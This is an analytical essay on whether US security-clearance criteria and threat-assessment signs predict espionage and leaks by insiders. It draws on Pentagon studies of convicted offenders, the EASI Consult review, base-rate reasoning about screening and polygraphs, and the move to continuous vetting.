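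Exfiltration here means deliberately removing material without permission from where it belongs, whether or not it is classified. The study covers people who were arrested after November 19, 1985, and were convicted or pleaded guilty by the end of 2017. It therefore excludes Edward Snowden, who has never stood trial, and Reality Winner, who pleaded guilty in 2018.

Two researchers separately read the public record of each case and coded it on 392 variables, such as the offender's job, motive and conduct before arrest. They then compared results, and a third researcher settled any disagreement that remained. The public record had large gaps, lacking the education of 39 offenders and the marital status of 42.

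Seventy-nine of the 83 were men. Their median age when they began was 35, and more than half were in the military. Fifty-three held a clearance at that point, 17 did not, and the status of the other 13 is unknown. Sixty-three took material for a foreign recipient, most often Russia or China, and only three gave it to journalists. The findings therefore apply much better to spies like Ana Montes than to leakers like Winner.

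### When they turned

Only nine of the 83 appear to have sought a job in order to take material. Even that number may be too high, because it includes people who kept a job for the same reason, for instance by refusing promotions that would have ended their access to secrets. The other 74 are cases in which Jaros and colleagues found no evidence of such a plan, so they could include people who hid it well. Still, nine is far fewer than 74, and the finding agrees with what Herbig and Wiskoff had concluded from an earlier set of spies.

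British government research suggests the same. The Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI), then the government's adviser on protective security, reviewed cases from the UK and abroad in its Insider Data Collection Study. *Personnel Security*, a leaflet from CPNI's successor, the National Protective Security Authority, attributes many of the acts in that study to employees who joined with no malicious intent and whose loyalties changed later. These cases are only loosely comparable, however, because CPNI's *Reducing Insider Risk* defines an insider as anyone, including a contractor or business partner, who exploits or intends to exploit legitimate access for unauthorized purposes. That definition covers a good deal of theft and fraud unrelated to secrets.

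Offenders have also been starting later in life. Herbig studied 209 Americans involved in espionage and related offenses and found that about a quarter of those who began before 1990 were 40 or older at the time, compared with half of those who began later. Many of these older offenders had presumably passed their first background investigation a decade or more earlier.

An entry check that could detect only existing plans would have caught at most about one in nine of the 83. Officials expect more than that from the adjudicative guidelines, and the study offers some evidence on whether the guidelines fit the people who were convicted.

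### Matching the guidelines by committing the crime

The researchers broke the 13 guidelines, in their 2005 version, into 75 specific disqualifying factors and checked each offender against all of them.

| Guideline | Offenders who matched, of 83 | Most common reason |
|---|---|---|
| K, handling protected information | 83 | Broke the rules for protecting information (81) |
| E, personal conduct | 82 | Broke a written commitment to the employer (80) |
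| C, foreign preference | 73 | Acted for a foreign interest against US security (71) |
| B, foreign influence | 64 | Had foreign contacts that could create a risk (44) |
| M, use of information technology | 27 | Put classified material on an unauthorized system (22) |
| J, criminal conduct | 25 | Faced an allegation of a crime or admitted one (24) |
| A, allegiance | 21 | Associated or sympathized with spies, saboteurs or terrorists (20) |
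| F, financial considerations | 21 | Could not or would not pay debts (9) |
| I, psychological conditions | 18 | Behaved in an unstable or irresponsible way (16) |
| G, alcohol consumption | 12 | Drank habitually or in binges (9) |
| H, drug involvement | 12 | Possessed illegal drugs (11) |
| D, sexual behavior | 11 | Was open to blackmail over it (8) |
| L, outside activities | 6 | Worked for a foreign or other outside interest (6) |

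The matches to Guidelines K and E are weaker evidence for those guidelines than they appear, because the researchers counted everything a person did before arrest, including the offense. Anyone who carries secret papers home and sells them has broken the rules on protecting information and a promise to an employer, and so matches both guidelines. Jaros and colleagues point out that by the time an offender matched these factors, it was probably too late to intervene.

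Some of the 75 factors exclude the offense itself, and these applied to far fewer of the 83 insiders. Four people continued careless security habits after a manager had warned them, the factor that best fits Teixeira. One had an earlier violation that damaged national security. Under Guideline E, 15 had a separate pattern of dishonesty or rule-breaking, and seven had been violent or disruptive at work. An adjudicator looking for such conduct before the crime would have found it in a small minority of the files.

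Foreign influence is the main exception. More than half the group, 44 people, had risky contacts with friends, relatives or business associates abroad, not counting any intelligence officer who was running the offender as a spy. But three-quarters of the group took material for foreign recipients, so the figure is of little use for understanding leakers. Nobody has published how many loyal employees with clearances have similar contacts, but the number must be large.

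Money was the most common motive, with 40 offenders, followed by ideology with 25 and revenge and career ambition with 13 each. But only 21 people matched any part of the financial guideline, so at least 19 of those who wanted money had no known financial problem. Jaros and colleagues concluded that the offenders acted out of greed more than debt. If so, a credit check would miss many of them, because greedy people can have good credit.

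Some debts may also be missing from the public record. News stories seldom include bank statements or credit reports, and the researchers recorded no match when the sources didn't mention financial problems. Similarly, they coded a person as childless if no source mentioned children, which gave them 58 childless offenders out of 83. Some of those 58 surely had children, and some of the 62 without a financial match may well have had debts. Sudden wealth helped expose Aldrich Ames, but it turned up in only eight cases, and it generally appears only after a spy has started receiving money.

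### Why the researchers preferred threat assessment

Jaros and colleagues tried a second list of signs, taken from behavioral threat assessment, a method that grew out of US Secret Service research on assassins. Schools and employers now use it to spot people who may be moving toward violence. Assessors look for alarming remarks or interests, signs of planning, recent upheavals in the person's life, and worry among people nearby, rather than judging whether the person has good character.

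The researchers turned these into ten variables, and 65 of the 83 offenders matched at least one:

- In 32 cases someone had noticed troubling behavior or a change in behavior.
- Twenty-one offenders had told someone what they were doing, usually a friend or a colleague, other than an accomplice or a handler.
- Twenty had suffered a setback at work, such as a demotion, a refusal of leave or the loss of a clearance, that contributed to the decision.
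- Sixteen had prepared for being caught, for example by getting a foreign passport.
- Fifteen had planned the removal, for example by scouting places to leave material.
- Twelve had shown a worrying interest, such as in surveillance equipment.
- Eight had gone through trouble in a marriage or relationship that contributed to the decision, and four had suffered another personal loss.

The ninth variable covered people who sought or kept a job for the access it gave them. The tenth, trouble over children, applied to no one.

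The researchers thought these signs were more useful because somebody could act on them. A friend who hears about stolen documents can call a security officer, and a manager who demotes an employee knows the next few months may be difficult. The researchers recommended teaching threat assessment to security staff and the general workforce. They also wanted the people who deliver disciplinary notices to learn how to calm a confrontation, and they wanted security staff to make sure that anyone who is fired loses access at once.

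That is sensible advice, but the figure of 65 out of 83 overstates the advantage. Several of the ten variables have the same flaw as Guideline K. Planning a theft is part of the theft, and a person who confides in a friend about stealing secrets may already have stolen them. Jaros and colleagues don't say how many people gave any sign before they first took something. The most promising variables are setbacks at work and worried colleagues, but each applies to only a minority of the cases. In 51 of the 83 cases, there is no public evidence that anyone noticed anything.

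In 23 of the 32 cases where people noticed, somebody made a report, and in the other nine there is no sign that anyone did. That is a better record than the one in Teixeira's unit, but reporting is probably less common than these cases suggest. The study included only people who had been arrested, and a report can lead to an arrest. Offenders whose colleagues kept quiet are more likely to have avoided arrest and so to be missing from the study.

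An experiment found a lower reporting rate. MITRE's *Economic Espionage* describes how researchers at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, sent employees three increasingly bold messages modeled on real approaches by foreign adversaries. No more than 39 percent reported them. Reporting a stranger's message should be easier than reporting a colleague, because it doesn't get a coworker into trouble, so the rate for colleagues could be even lower. However, an odd email is also easier to ignore than an outburst in the office.

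A report is also only the start. Montes's co-worker reported her in 1996, and she went on spying for another five years.

### The critical path

The lists of signs don't explain how an ordinary employee comes to betray an employer. The best-known attempt to explain this is the four-stage "critical path" that Shaw and Sellers described in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, published in 2015 in the CIA's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*.

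An employee arrives with predispositions, such as a disorder that affects judgment, difficulty getting along with people, a history of breaking rules, or ties to a hostile group. The employee then comes under personal, professional or financial stress and begins to behave in ways that others notice, such as missing work, quarreling or breaking security rules. Finally, the employer responds badly. Managers may ignore the behavior, investigate it poorly, or dismiss the employee so harshly that a grievance becomes a wish for revenge.

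Shaw and Sellers argue that the risk grows as these factors accumulate, roughly in that order. Very few employees show all of them, and good management or a change of circumstances can stop someone from progressing further.

The last stage is the most useful part of the model because it considers the employer's actions. It fits Edward Lee Howard, who took what he knew to the KGB after the CIA fired him, and Manning, whose superiors disabled her rifle but didn't restrict her access to classified information. It doesn't fit Glenn Shriver at all, since Chinese intelligence officers were paying him before he had an employer.

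Once a reader knows that someone betrayed a trust, almost anything unusual in that person's life will fit one of the earlier stages. Shaw and Sellers include Manning's gender identity and the bullying she suffered among her predispositions. For Montes, they cite her travel, including childhood summers with her family in Puerto Rico and a student year in Madrid. Thousands of loyal officials have also been bullied or studied abroad.

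The figures behind the model also differ widely from those in the Pentagon study.

| Sign | Research that Shaw and Sellers cite | Jaros and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Trouble with alcohol | 20 of 24 convicted spies (83%) | 12 of 83 (14%) |
| Bad experience at work beforehand | 92% of insiders who gave secrets to a foreign government | 20 of 83 (24%) |
| Conduct that others noticed | 80% of offenders in research on computer systems | 32 of 83 (39%) |
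| Someone else knew of the plan or the act | 31% of attacks on financial firms | 21 of 83 (25%) |

The figures differ partly because the last two in the middle column include attacks on computers, but most of the difference probably comes from definitions and sources. The 92 percent includes poor performance reviews, stressful offices and quarrels with colleagues, and almost anyone who has worked somewhere for ten years has probably experienced at least one of these. The Pentagon researchers, by contrast, counted a setback only if it seemed to contribute to the decision to take material. The 20 spies with alcohol trouble include people who began drinking more after they started spying, so for some of them the drinking may have been a result of the crime. Estimates for the same warning sign range from 14 to 83 percent, so neither number is a sound basis for deciding how much an employee's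 drinking matters.

Shaw and Sellers suggest that investigators could give an employee points for each factor and compare the total with those of known offenders. But they concede that the ability of such methods to predict who will act is "not well established". They present the path mainly as a way to organize what is known about people who have already attracted concern, and to decide whom to look at first. That use is reasonable, but using the path to screen a whole workforce would require evidence they don't claim to have.

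### How the material left

The Pentagon researchers also determined how people got material out in 45 cases. Seventeen people carried it out in a briefcase, gym bag or other container, and seven hid it in their clothes, as Winner did. Ten used email or fax, four misused the cards that allow couriers to carry classified papers, and ten memorized what they wanted, as Montes did.

Jaros and colleagues concluded that the department monitored its networks better than it monitored what people carried out of its buildings. They recommended fewer places to print or copy sensitive files, and random searches of people leaving. A Pentagon commission had recommended in 1985 that briefcases be open to inspection on the way in and out. The department never adopted the policy, presumably because it seemed impractical with more than 25,000 people passing through the Pentagon every day. Brian Regan, who was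 arrested in 2001, carried out more than 20,000 pages in his gym bag. Random searches might have stopped him before he had taken them all.

Limits on clearance levels may also work. In the 23 cases where both the offender's clearance level and the classification of the material are known, nobody took material classified above their own clearance. The sample is small, and some of these people may not have wanted anything more secret, but this is what we would expect if most offenders take what they already have access to.

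### Offenders who held no clearance

Herbig divided her 209 offenders by when they began. The share with no clearance at the start rose from 18 percent in 1947–1979 to 28 percent in the 1980s and 43 percent in 1990–2015. This trend seems to suggest that clearances are becoming irrelevant. A reader could infer that spies increasingly get around the clearance system, or that vetting now keeps them out and they find other ways in.

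Herbig names all 62 of these people and gives the source of their material. Sorting her list by period shows what changed:

| Source of material | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accomplice's access or memory | 7 | 10 | 5 |
| Own earlier access, from memory or kept papers | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Unclassified material, including restricted exports | 4 | 1 | 16 |
| Theft | 0 | 4 | 1 |
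| None; only claimed to have access | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All offenders without a clearance | 12 | 21 | 29 |

More than half of the recent group passed material that was not classified. John Yai, a Los Angeles businessman, sent North Korea public information about American policy and went to prison for acting as its agent. Shriver is also in this group. The espionage laws don't always require that the information be classified, and other laws punish people who secretly work for a foreign government or export military technology. Herbig explains that such prosecutions have risen and her database now holds more of them.

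Without the unclassified cases, 8 of 64 people lacked a clearance in the first period (about 13 percent), 20 of 73 in the second (about 27 percent) and 13 of 51 in the third (about 25 percent). Excluding those cases removes the rise since the 1980s, most of which reflects a change in what the government prosecutes and what Herbig counts as espionage.

Many of the others depended on somebody's clearance. Gwendolyn Myers never had access to secrets, but her husband Kendall, a State Department analyst, did, so his vetting was the relevant one. He memorized documents or took notes, and she typed up what he brought home so it could go to Cuba. Robert Hoffman had retired from the Navy when he wrote down what he remembered about tracking submarines. He believed he was writing for Russians, but the men were from the FBI. No agency can withdraw what a former employee knows, so the nondisclosure agreement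 and the threat of prosecution are about the only safeguards left for people like him.

In Herbig's count of classic espionage, meaning the passing of protected defense information to a foreign power, 134 of 186 offenders (72 percent) held a clearance when they began. Another 30 used an old clearance or an accomplice's access. Most spies have clearances because people with clearances have access to secrets, so the 72 percent is not a failure rate for clearances, nor does the 43 percent show that clearances are irrelevant. Testing whether vetting lowers the risk would require comparing people with the same access who had and had not been vetted.

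### The people missing from the research

Everyone in the Pentagon study was caught and convicted, and nearly everyone in Herbig's database was at least identified, but leakers are seldom identified. According to Herbig, agencies referred 153 leaks to the Justice Department between 2005 and 2009. The department opened 26 cases and identified 14 suspects, but none of the cases led to an indictment. The few leakers who reach court may be unusually careless, or the government may have been unusually keen to punish their leaks.

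Spies who volunteer are probably overrepresented as well. Twenty-eight of the 83 dealt with an undercover agent or informant, and such operations work best on someone who is looking for a buyer. A patient spy with a trained handler is harder to catch and less likely to confide in friends or alarm colleagues, so the true share of offenders who give warnings could be lower than the 39 percent whose behavior somebody noticed.

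Both studies also lack a comparison group of people who had the same access and kept their secrets. Without one, it is hard to tell whether a trait is more common among offenders than among their colleagues. The one trait that the Pentagon researchers were ready to call typical was being male, and 95 percent of their offenders were men. But Herbig reports that men hold four times as many government and military jobs with access to secrets as women do. If so, a group picked at random from those jobs would be about 80 percent male. Men still seem to offend more often than their numbers would suggest, but the difference is much smaller than it first appears. Neither study offers even a rough comparison for debts, drinking, foreign relatives or demotions.

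Hindsight affects the coding. The researchers knew that every subject was guilty when they judged whether a foreign friend "could have created" a risk or whether a demotion had contributed to the crime. Using two coders protects against individual mistakes, but not against an assumption they share. The journalists who supplied much of the raw material also looked for oddities in the lives of people they knew had been arrested, and journalists rarely profile analysts who drink and quarrel with their supervisors but never leak.

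Jaros and colleagues acknowledge that they covered only one department and relied on public sources, and they recommend that future studies use personnel and investigative files. Those files would help fill in the missing information about debts and show what managers knew at the time. They would help far more if researchers also drew files on employees who never offended, mixed the two sets, and had coders work without knowing which was which. Such a study would still be retrospective and start from known offenders. No public study has tracked cleared people from their first investigation to see who later commits such offenses.

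## Whether the clearance criteria predict betrayal

A direct test of the clearance criteria would follow applicants with and without debts, foreign relatives or other issues for ten or twenty years and compare how many in each group betrayed secrets. The consulting firm EASI Consult (2009), which reviewed the science behind the adjudicative guidelines for the US government, knew of no such study. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence released the firm's papers in 2016 under the Freedom of Information Act.

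A criterion can predict betrayal even if nobody has measured how well, and EASI Consult thought that some of the guidelines had reasonable indirect support. But betrayal is rare, which limits how much an adjudicator can learn from even a good criterion.

### Three levels of evidence

EASI Consult sorted the research by how close it comes to an actual clearance decision.

| Level | What the research connects | Example of a question |
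|---|---|---|
| 1 | Something in a person's history with later handling of secrets | Do people with foreign relatives spy more often? |
| 2 | Something in a person's history with an attitude that might lead to a violation | Do dual citizens feel less attached to the United States? |
| 3 | An attitude with behavior, usually outside security work | Do students who approve of cheating cheat more? |

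Only Level 1 research can measure predictive validity directly. For allegiance and foreign ties, EASI Consult found only case studies of spies at this level. These have no comparison group, and neither do the later studies of convicted offenders. The firm knew of one exception, a 2003 dissertation by Thompson that compared caught spies with similar people who had not spied. It covered drugs, money, crime, alcohol and emotional problems, but not foreign ties. Because it started with known spies, it also could not show by itself how many applicants with the same problems go on to spy.

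Much of the remaining evidence concerns students, drivers and drinkers. EASI Consult relied heavily on the theory of planned behavior, which the psychologist Icek Ajzen set out in 1991. According to this theory, people tend to do what they intend to do, provided they think they can. Their intentions depend on whether they approve of the act, whether they feel capable of it, and what they think people important to them expect.

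The theory has predicted small-scale dishonesty fairly well. In one study of cheating, lying to get out of exams, and shoplifting, students' intentions correlated at 0.52 with what they did, which accounts for about a quarter of the variation in their behavior. An analysis of 107 studies found more cheating among students who approved of it, thought others accepted it, and believed they were good at it.

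This only partly supports the guidelines, because investigators mostly collect facts about past conduct. In most of the studies, past conduct improved the predictions slightly. EASI Consult concluded that past conduct is a good guide mainly when the behavior is a habit or nothing important has changed. A clearance is an important change, because it gives the new employee secrets that she may come to object to or be tempted to sell.

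An applicant's intentions would probably be a better guide, but an investigator can't easily learn them. An applicant who plans to steal secrets has a strong reason to lie, while a student has little reason to lie to a researcher about cheating. Espionage is also too rare to study in a sample of a few hundred people, which is enough to study cheating among students.

EASI Consult also warned against inferring too much from a clean record. Research on ordinary workplaces suggests that bad conduct and good conduct have partly different causes, so an employee who never steals may still be careless or unhelpful. The firm found no evidence that people are more reliable or have better judgment merely because they have never acted against the United States.

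### Research since 2009

Later researchers have had much better data on spies and clearance decisions, but in two of the larger projects they still did not connect an applicant's history with later conduct.

The first used Project Slammer, in which government psychologists and security specialists interviewed 45 convicted American spies between 1985 and 1998, for an average of 14 hours each. MITRE's *Insider Threat Psycho-social Indicator Research* turned the interviews into 679 variables, from childhood to the crime itself, and compared the spies with US national averages. That is better than no comparison, but most Americans have never applied for a clearance, so a difference between the spies and the public might only be a difference between people who do secret work and people who don't. MITRE wanted to collect the same information on employees it could assume were loyal, but needed more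 funding.

The other project, Miller's (2018) *Data Analysis of Security Clearance Appeal Decisions*, a draft report from Carnegie Mellon University, assembled 20,514 rulings from the Pentagon office that hears contractors' clearance appeals. Miller wanted to learn which guidelines, and which lies on the questionnaire, were associated with winning or losing. The results could help applicants and their employers understand what judges care about. They can't show whether the judges are right, because the data cover the rulings and not what the applicants did afterward. If judges overestimate the danger of an old debt, a statistical model of their rulings will reproduce that error.

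The Pentagon closed PERSEREC, the research center that produced the studies by Herbig and by Jaros and colleagues, on October 1, 2024, according to the center's parent, the Pentagon's Office of People Analytics. That office keeps the old reports online. A study that follows applicants for decades needs an institution that will last at least as long, and PERSEREC was an obvious candidate to run one.

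### The case for looking at foreign ties

EASI Consult found the most support for Guidelines A, B, C and L, which cover allegiance, foreign influence, foreign preference and outside activities. It concluded that people's attachments to countries and groups affect how they behave toward those countries and groups, and that adjudicators are therefore right to consider foreign attachments.

Part of the support comes from comparing 37 spies with 1,084 applicants. The spies were Americans from 1990 to 2007 whom Herbig had described in a 2008 study, and the applicants had gone through the investigation then used for Top Secret access.

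- Among the spies, 46 percent showed allegiance to another country or cause. None of the applicants had a significant issue under Guideline A.
- Either 58 or 41 percent of the spies had relatives or close friends abroad, depending on which of Herbig's tables is right. Among the applicants, 7.6 percent had an important issue under Guideline B and 16.9 percent had any issue at all.
- Divided loyalty was a motive for 29 of the 37 spies and the only motive for eight.

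These differences are large, but the two groups are measured differently. A spy counts as having foreign ties if he has a cousin in Manila. An applicant with the same cousin might have no "issue" on file, because the investigator saw nothing to worry about. The spies may also have formed some of their ties after they received their clearances, and Herbig's study didn't make clear which came first. EASI Consult itself pointed out this timing problem, and thought that many thousands of cleared people probably have foreign attachments and never spy.

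Relatives seem to recruit spies less often than Guideline B might suggest. About a third of the spies began spying after being recruited: eight by a foreign intelligence service, four by acquaintances, and only one by a family member.

The Level 2 evidence is about dual citizenship. In two surveys of first-generation Latino immigrants in the United States, each with more than 4,000 people, dual citizens identified less with the country and took less part in its civic life than those who held only US citizenship. Canadian census data on more than two million people were consistent with these results. But a weaker sense of being American is very different from a willingness to betray the country, and many native-born citizens don't vote either.

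Other research suggests that the guidelines exaggerate how much two loyalties conflict. Many immigrants keep their original culture while taking part in the new one, and those who do tend to adapt best. Studies of workers found that they could be loyal to both their company and their union while the two cooperated, but felt they had to choose when relations turned hostile. If national loyalties work the same way, a tie to a friendly country should worry an adjudicator much less than a tie to a hostile one, and a tie that was harmless at the first investigation could become a problem after a diplomatic crisis.

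EASI Consult wanted adjudicators to look at how applicants had handled such conflicts before and use a structured scale to combine evidence from several guidelines. It also suggested merging Guidelines B and L, but the directive that took effect in 2017 kept them separate.

None of these studies deliberately sampled people in cleared jobs, and EASI Consult acknowledged that it had no direct evidence that clearance decisions reduce violations. The findings also have little bearing on leakers. Foreign loyalty doesn't explain why Manning, Snowden, Winner or Teixeira disclosed secrets, so all four would have passed even a perfect test for it.

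### Policies, predictions and verdicts

Some grounds for denying a clearance can be justified without scientific evidence that they predict betrayal. A government can reasonably deny a clearance to someone who has helped a saboteur, however unlikely he is to do it again. EASI Consult called this a policy reason and thought it supported Guideline A more strongly than any research did.

Most of the conditions in Guidelines B, C and L, by contrast, depend on evidence that they predict betrayal. Owning a business abroad, for example, is legal and harms nobody. It counts against an applicant only because officials think it makes a later betrayal more likely, which could be false. The same reasoning applies to debts and drinking. The firm put 15 of the 24 conditions in the three guidelines in this group, though no security official had checked its classification.

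EASI Consult also distinguished between two kinds of judgment. An adjudicator considering a new applicant is usually predicting what she will do. An adjudicator reconsidering someone who has a clearance may instead be deciding whether he is already working against the United States. The second judgment requires evidence of something that has happened, such as a payment or a meeting, but no theory about how debts or foreign relatives lead to espionage.

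On this view, Guideline A could be much more useful in a reinvestigation than at entry. EASI Consult calculated that reviews of allegiance might have led as many as 46 percent of the 37 spies to lose their clearances. This upper limit assumes that a reviewer would have seen everything researchers learned after the arrests. Ames and Montes were both reinvestigated while they were spying, and both kept their access. EASI Consult also noted that nobody knows how many loyal employees such reviews would wrongly flag.

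### A rare crime and a common warning sign

Of the 1,084 applicants in the review's sample, 398 had at least one important issue under the guidelines. That is 37 percent.

If one applicant in 10,000 will eventually betray a secret, and every such person is among the 37 percent whom the criteria flag, investigators would flag about 3,700 of every 10,000 applicants, and all but one would be false positives. A flagged applicant's risk would be 1 in 3,700, compared with 1 in 10,000 for applicants in general, so a flag would be very weak evidence about any one person even though the criteria missed no one.

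The general formula is a version of Bayes' theorem:

risk for a flagged person = (b × s) ÷ (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

Here *b* is the base rate, *s* is the share of betrayers whom the criteria flag, and *f* is the share of harmless people whom they flag. When betrayal is rare, the result is close to *b* multiplied by *s* ÷ *f*. If the criteria flag 37 percent of harmless people, a flagged person is therefore at most 2.7 times as likely to betray as the average person screened, even if the criteria flag every betrayer. For a flagged person to have a 50 percent chance of betraying, the criteria would have to flag every betrayer and only one harmless person in 10,000.

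The example favors the criteria by assuming that they flag every betrayer. If only half of betrayers had an important issue, a flagged person's risk would be about 1 in 7,300. If 37 percent did, the flag would not help predict betrayal, because betrayers would have important issues as often as everyone else.

The base rate is also uncertain. One of the review's papers gives a guess of up to 50 espionage convictions a year. That looks far too high, because Herbig found 209 offenders from 1947 to 2015, or about three a year. The table shows what each rate would imply if about 4 million people hold clearances and each holds one for 20 years.

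| Assumption | Chance that a cleared person offends | Chance if flagged, with every offender flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 50 offenders a year | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 1,500 |
| The example above | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 3,700 |
| 3 offenders a year | 1 in 66,000 | 1 in 24,000 |

The true rate for all kinds of betrayal must be higher than the rate in the last row, because Herbig could count only known offenders and few leakers are ever identified. But the conclusion would hold even if the rate were many times higher. If one cleared person in 1,000 were a future betrayer, a flagged person would still have only a 1 in 370 chance of being one.

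Guideline B, a narrower criterion, predicts betrayal better. Based on the figures for spies' and applicants' foreign ties, an issue under this guideline would multiply the risk by between 2.4 and 7.6, depending on which percentages one compares. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the risk would then be between 1 in 4,100 and 1 in 1,300. Even the higher figure probably overstates how well the guideline predicts betrayal, because a foreign relative is easier to find in a spy's biography than in an applicant's list of issues.

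There is a good argument for refusing people even at such long odds, because a betrayal can get people killed, while someone who is refused usually loses only a job. If each refusal costs $20,000 in recruitment and lost work, turning away 3,700 people to stop one betrayer would cost $74 million, which the CIA might well have paid to get rid of Ames.

The argument would be stronger if the criteria flagged fewer people. No agency could refuse more than a third of its applicants and still fill its jobs, especially those that require foreign languages and so attract people with foreign relatives. The number of people refused for each betrayer caught doubles if the criteria catch only half the betrayers, and it would be much higher still if betrayal were only as common as known espionage.

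The guidelines look more useful if the aim is to avoid employees who are careless with secrets. Suppose one person in 20 commits a security violation, and people with an important issue are twice as likely to do so as people without one. About 7 percent of the flagged group would commit a violation, compared with under 4 percent of the others. An employer could reasonably take that difference into account. But it is a difference in violations such as leaving a safe unlocked, and most people who do that are not spies.

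### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, worked through a similar problem in their 2003 report on the polygraph. They imagined an agency with 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and a polygraph with an accuracy index of 0.90, which is generous for a screening test. At that accuracy, a randomly chosen spy would look more deceptive than a randomly chosen loyal employee nine times out of ten.

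The agency can decide how suspicious a chart has to look before someone fails.

| How the agency sets the test | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| To catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 |
| To avoid false alarms | 2 | 39 | 8 |

On the first setting, about 200 people fail for every spy among them. On the second, few loyal employees fail, but most of the spies pass. Passing everybody would classify 99.9 percent of employees correctly, compared with just over 99.5 percent for the second setting. The National Academies concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough to justify relying on it to screen federal employees, though they accepted that it might deter some people or draw out admissions.

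The ten spies in the polygraph example are already spying, so the base rate is a problem for verdicts as well as predictions. The example also assumes a rate of one in 1,000, ten times the rate I would need for the applicants above, and a better test than anyone has shown the guidelines to be.

A weak test can still be useful if the agency investigates people who fail instead of dismissing them. The polygraph reduces the number of employees the agency would have to investigate for each spy it hopes to find from 1,000 to 200. Suppose it then examines the bank records and travel of all 1,606 people who failed, using a method that catches nine spies in ten and wrongly implicates one loyal employee in 100. That would leave about seven spies and 16 loyal employees, a small enough group to investigate closely. The CIA and FBI team that caught Ames did something like this when it compared suspects'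 finances with their contacts.

The guidelines can be defended with the same reply. Investigators already collect credit reports and lists of foreign relatives, so using them to decide whom to question further adds little cost. But this works only if the second check does not repeat the mistakes of the first, as it would if nerves made an employee fail a polygraph and then give a bad impression in an interview. Officials must also stay alert to the people who pass, since two of the ten spies are among them.

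Further inquiry also helps only if there is something to find. Investigators may find hidden payments or meetings if an applicant is already a spy, but not if she is honest now and will turn against her employer in eight years. A flag that prompts further inquiry is therefore much more useful for finding present spies than for predicting future ones, and most offenders seem to have decided to betray their employer only after they were hired.

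### The applicants who never get access

Adjudicators excuse most of the issues that investigators find. Crawford, Youpa and Hagan (2000), in *An Analysis of Clearance Review Decisions by the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals*, give the Pentagon's figures for 1998. The department issued 308,495 clearances and approved 90,184 people for sensitive compartmented information. It denied 890 clearances and 224 requests for compartmented access, or about one decision in 360. That rate is far below the 37 percent of Top Secret applicants who had an important issue, though the two aren't directly comparable because the 1998 figures are old and cover every level of clearance.

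The Pentagon refused so few people that it could have kept out many future betrayers only if it was extraordinarily good at recognizing them. Refusing the same number at random would have stopped about one betrayer in 360, and doing ten times better than chance would have stopped one in 36.

This may understate the effect of screening. The department recorded 17,833 unfavorable outcomes that year, including revocations. It never finished 14,703 of these cases because the person was no longer under its authority. Some of these people had presumably changed jobs, but others may have left because they expected a refusal. If all the unfavorable outcomes count as people kept out, the share rises to about 4 percent, and a process ten times better than chance would stop roughly four betrayers in ten, though nobody has shown whether the actual process is that accurate.

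No one can count the betrayals that refusals prevented, because a refused applicant's file doesn't show whether she would have sold secrets or guarded them for 30 years. Shriver is a rare exception because he confessed. An agency could compare the number of leaks before and after it tightened its standards, but so few cases are known, and so many leaks go unsolved, that a change of two or three would not show whether the new standards worked.

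The missing applicants also complicate any study of those who were cleared. If researchers found that cleared employees with debts betray secrets no more often than their colleagues, debt might not matter, or it might matter but adjudicators had refused the dangerous debtors and cleared the ones with good explanations. Records on cleared employees can't separate the two possibilities. The cleanest test would be to give access to some refused applicants at random and see what happened, but no government would do that.

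Disagreements between decision-makers could partly substitute for evidence about how people who were refused clearance would have behaved with access. In 742 cases involving military and civilian employees, a judge heard the person and made a recommendation, and an appeal board then decided. Crawford and colleagues found that the boards followed the judges about 80 percent of the time, so in about 150 cases the person's access depended on who had the last word. Researchers could follow the people who were cleared over an objection, since they probably resemble those who were refused. But 150 people are far too few to study a crime that one in 10,000 commits. Researchers would have to look at more common misconduct, such as mishandling documents, and hope that it has similar causes.

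Because the government clears nearly everyone with debts, foreign relatives or a drinking problem, it could follow most of them to test whether the criteria predict betrayal. The Pentagon was making more than 400,000 eligibility decisions a year in the late 1990s. If one person in 10,000 betrayed secrets, a single year's group would eventually include about 40 betrayers. If important issues had no predictive value, about 15 of the 40 should have had such an issue when they were cleared. If 30 did, that would be strong evidence for the criteria, at least as a way to choose whom to watch. At the rate of known espionage, though, the same group would include only about six offenders, so researchers would need to combine the records of many years.

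## Continuous vetting and the leaks that came after it

Most people who betray secrets seem to decide to do so after they receive a clearance, which is a good reason to keep checking them. The US government used to repeat the background investigation periodically, most recently every six years for Top Secret and every ten for Secret. In 2018 it launched a reform called Trusted Workforce 2.0, which has replaced nearly all of those reinvestigations with continuous vetting. Officials can now learn of an arrest or a bad debt within weeks instead of years. That would prevent leaks only if leakers tend to have such problems before they leak, and if officials act on them in time.

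### How officials handle an alert

Investigators once had to pull records by hand. Now an automated system searches databases and alerts security officials to possible trouble, such as an arrest or a suspicious financial transaction, according to Federal News Network's *'Trusted Workforce 2.0' ushers in new era of personnel vetting*. In February, DCSA also began enrolling the wider contractor workforce in Rap Back, an FBI service that sends an alert when police arrest someone whose fingerprints it holds (DCSA, 2026). Cleared people are supposed to report many of these events themselves, but an official told the network that some had forgotten to report arrests, foreign travel, lawsuits or a change in marital status.

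Security staff first judge how serious an alert is and whether anyone has already reported the matter. They can close a minor alert quickly, but they send a serious one to an investigator for more facts and then to an adjudicator, who applies the same 13 guidelines used in initial vetting. In Biometric Update's *DCSA rolls out continuous vetting for non-sensitive federal workforce*, an official named Green said that analysts want to hear about bad debt early so they can understand the circumstances.

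Jamison (2026) reported in *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* that the Department of Homeland Security alone handled more than 500,000 alerts in one recent quarter and took an average of 13 days to review them. The department rated 92 percent of them low risk, 6 percent medium and 2 percent high. Even the high-risk group would come to about 10,000 alerts in three months.

LaToya Coleman, who runs security at the contractor ManTech, told a government advisory committee in September 2026 that unresolved alerts had kept employees from moving to new jobs. She wanted DCSA to publish expected processing times and to let companies' own security officers help. DCSA said it had trouble reaching some of the people concerned.

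### The reform in 2026

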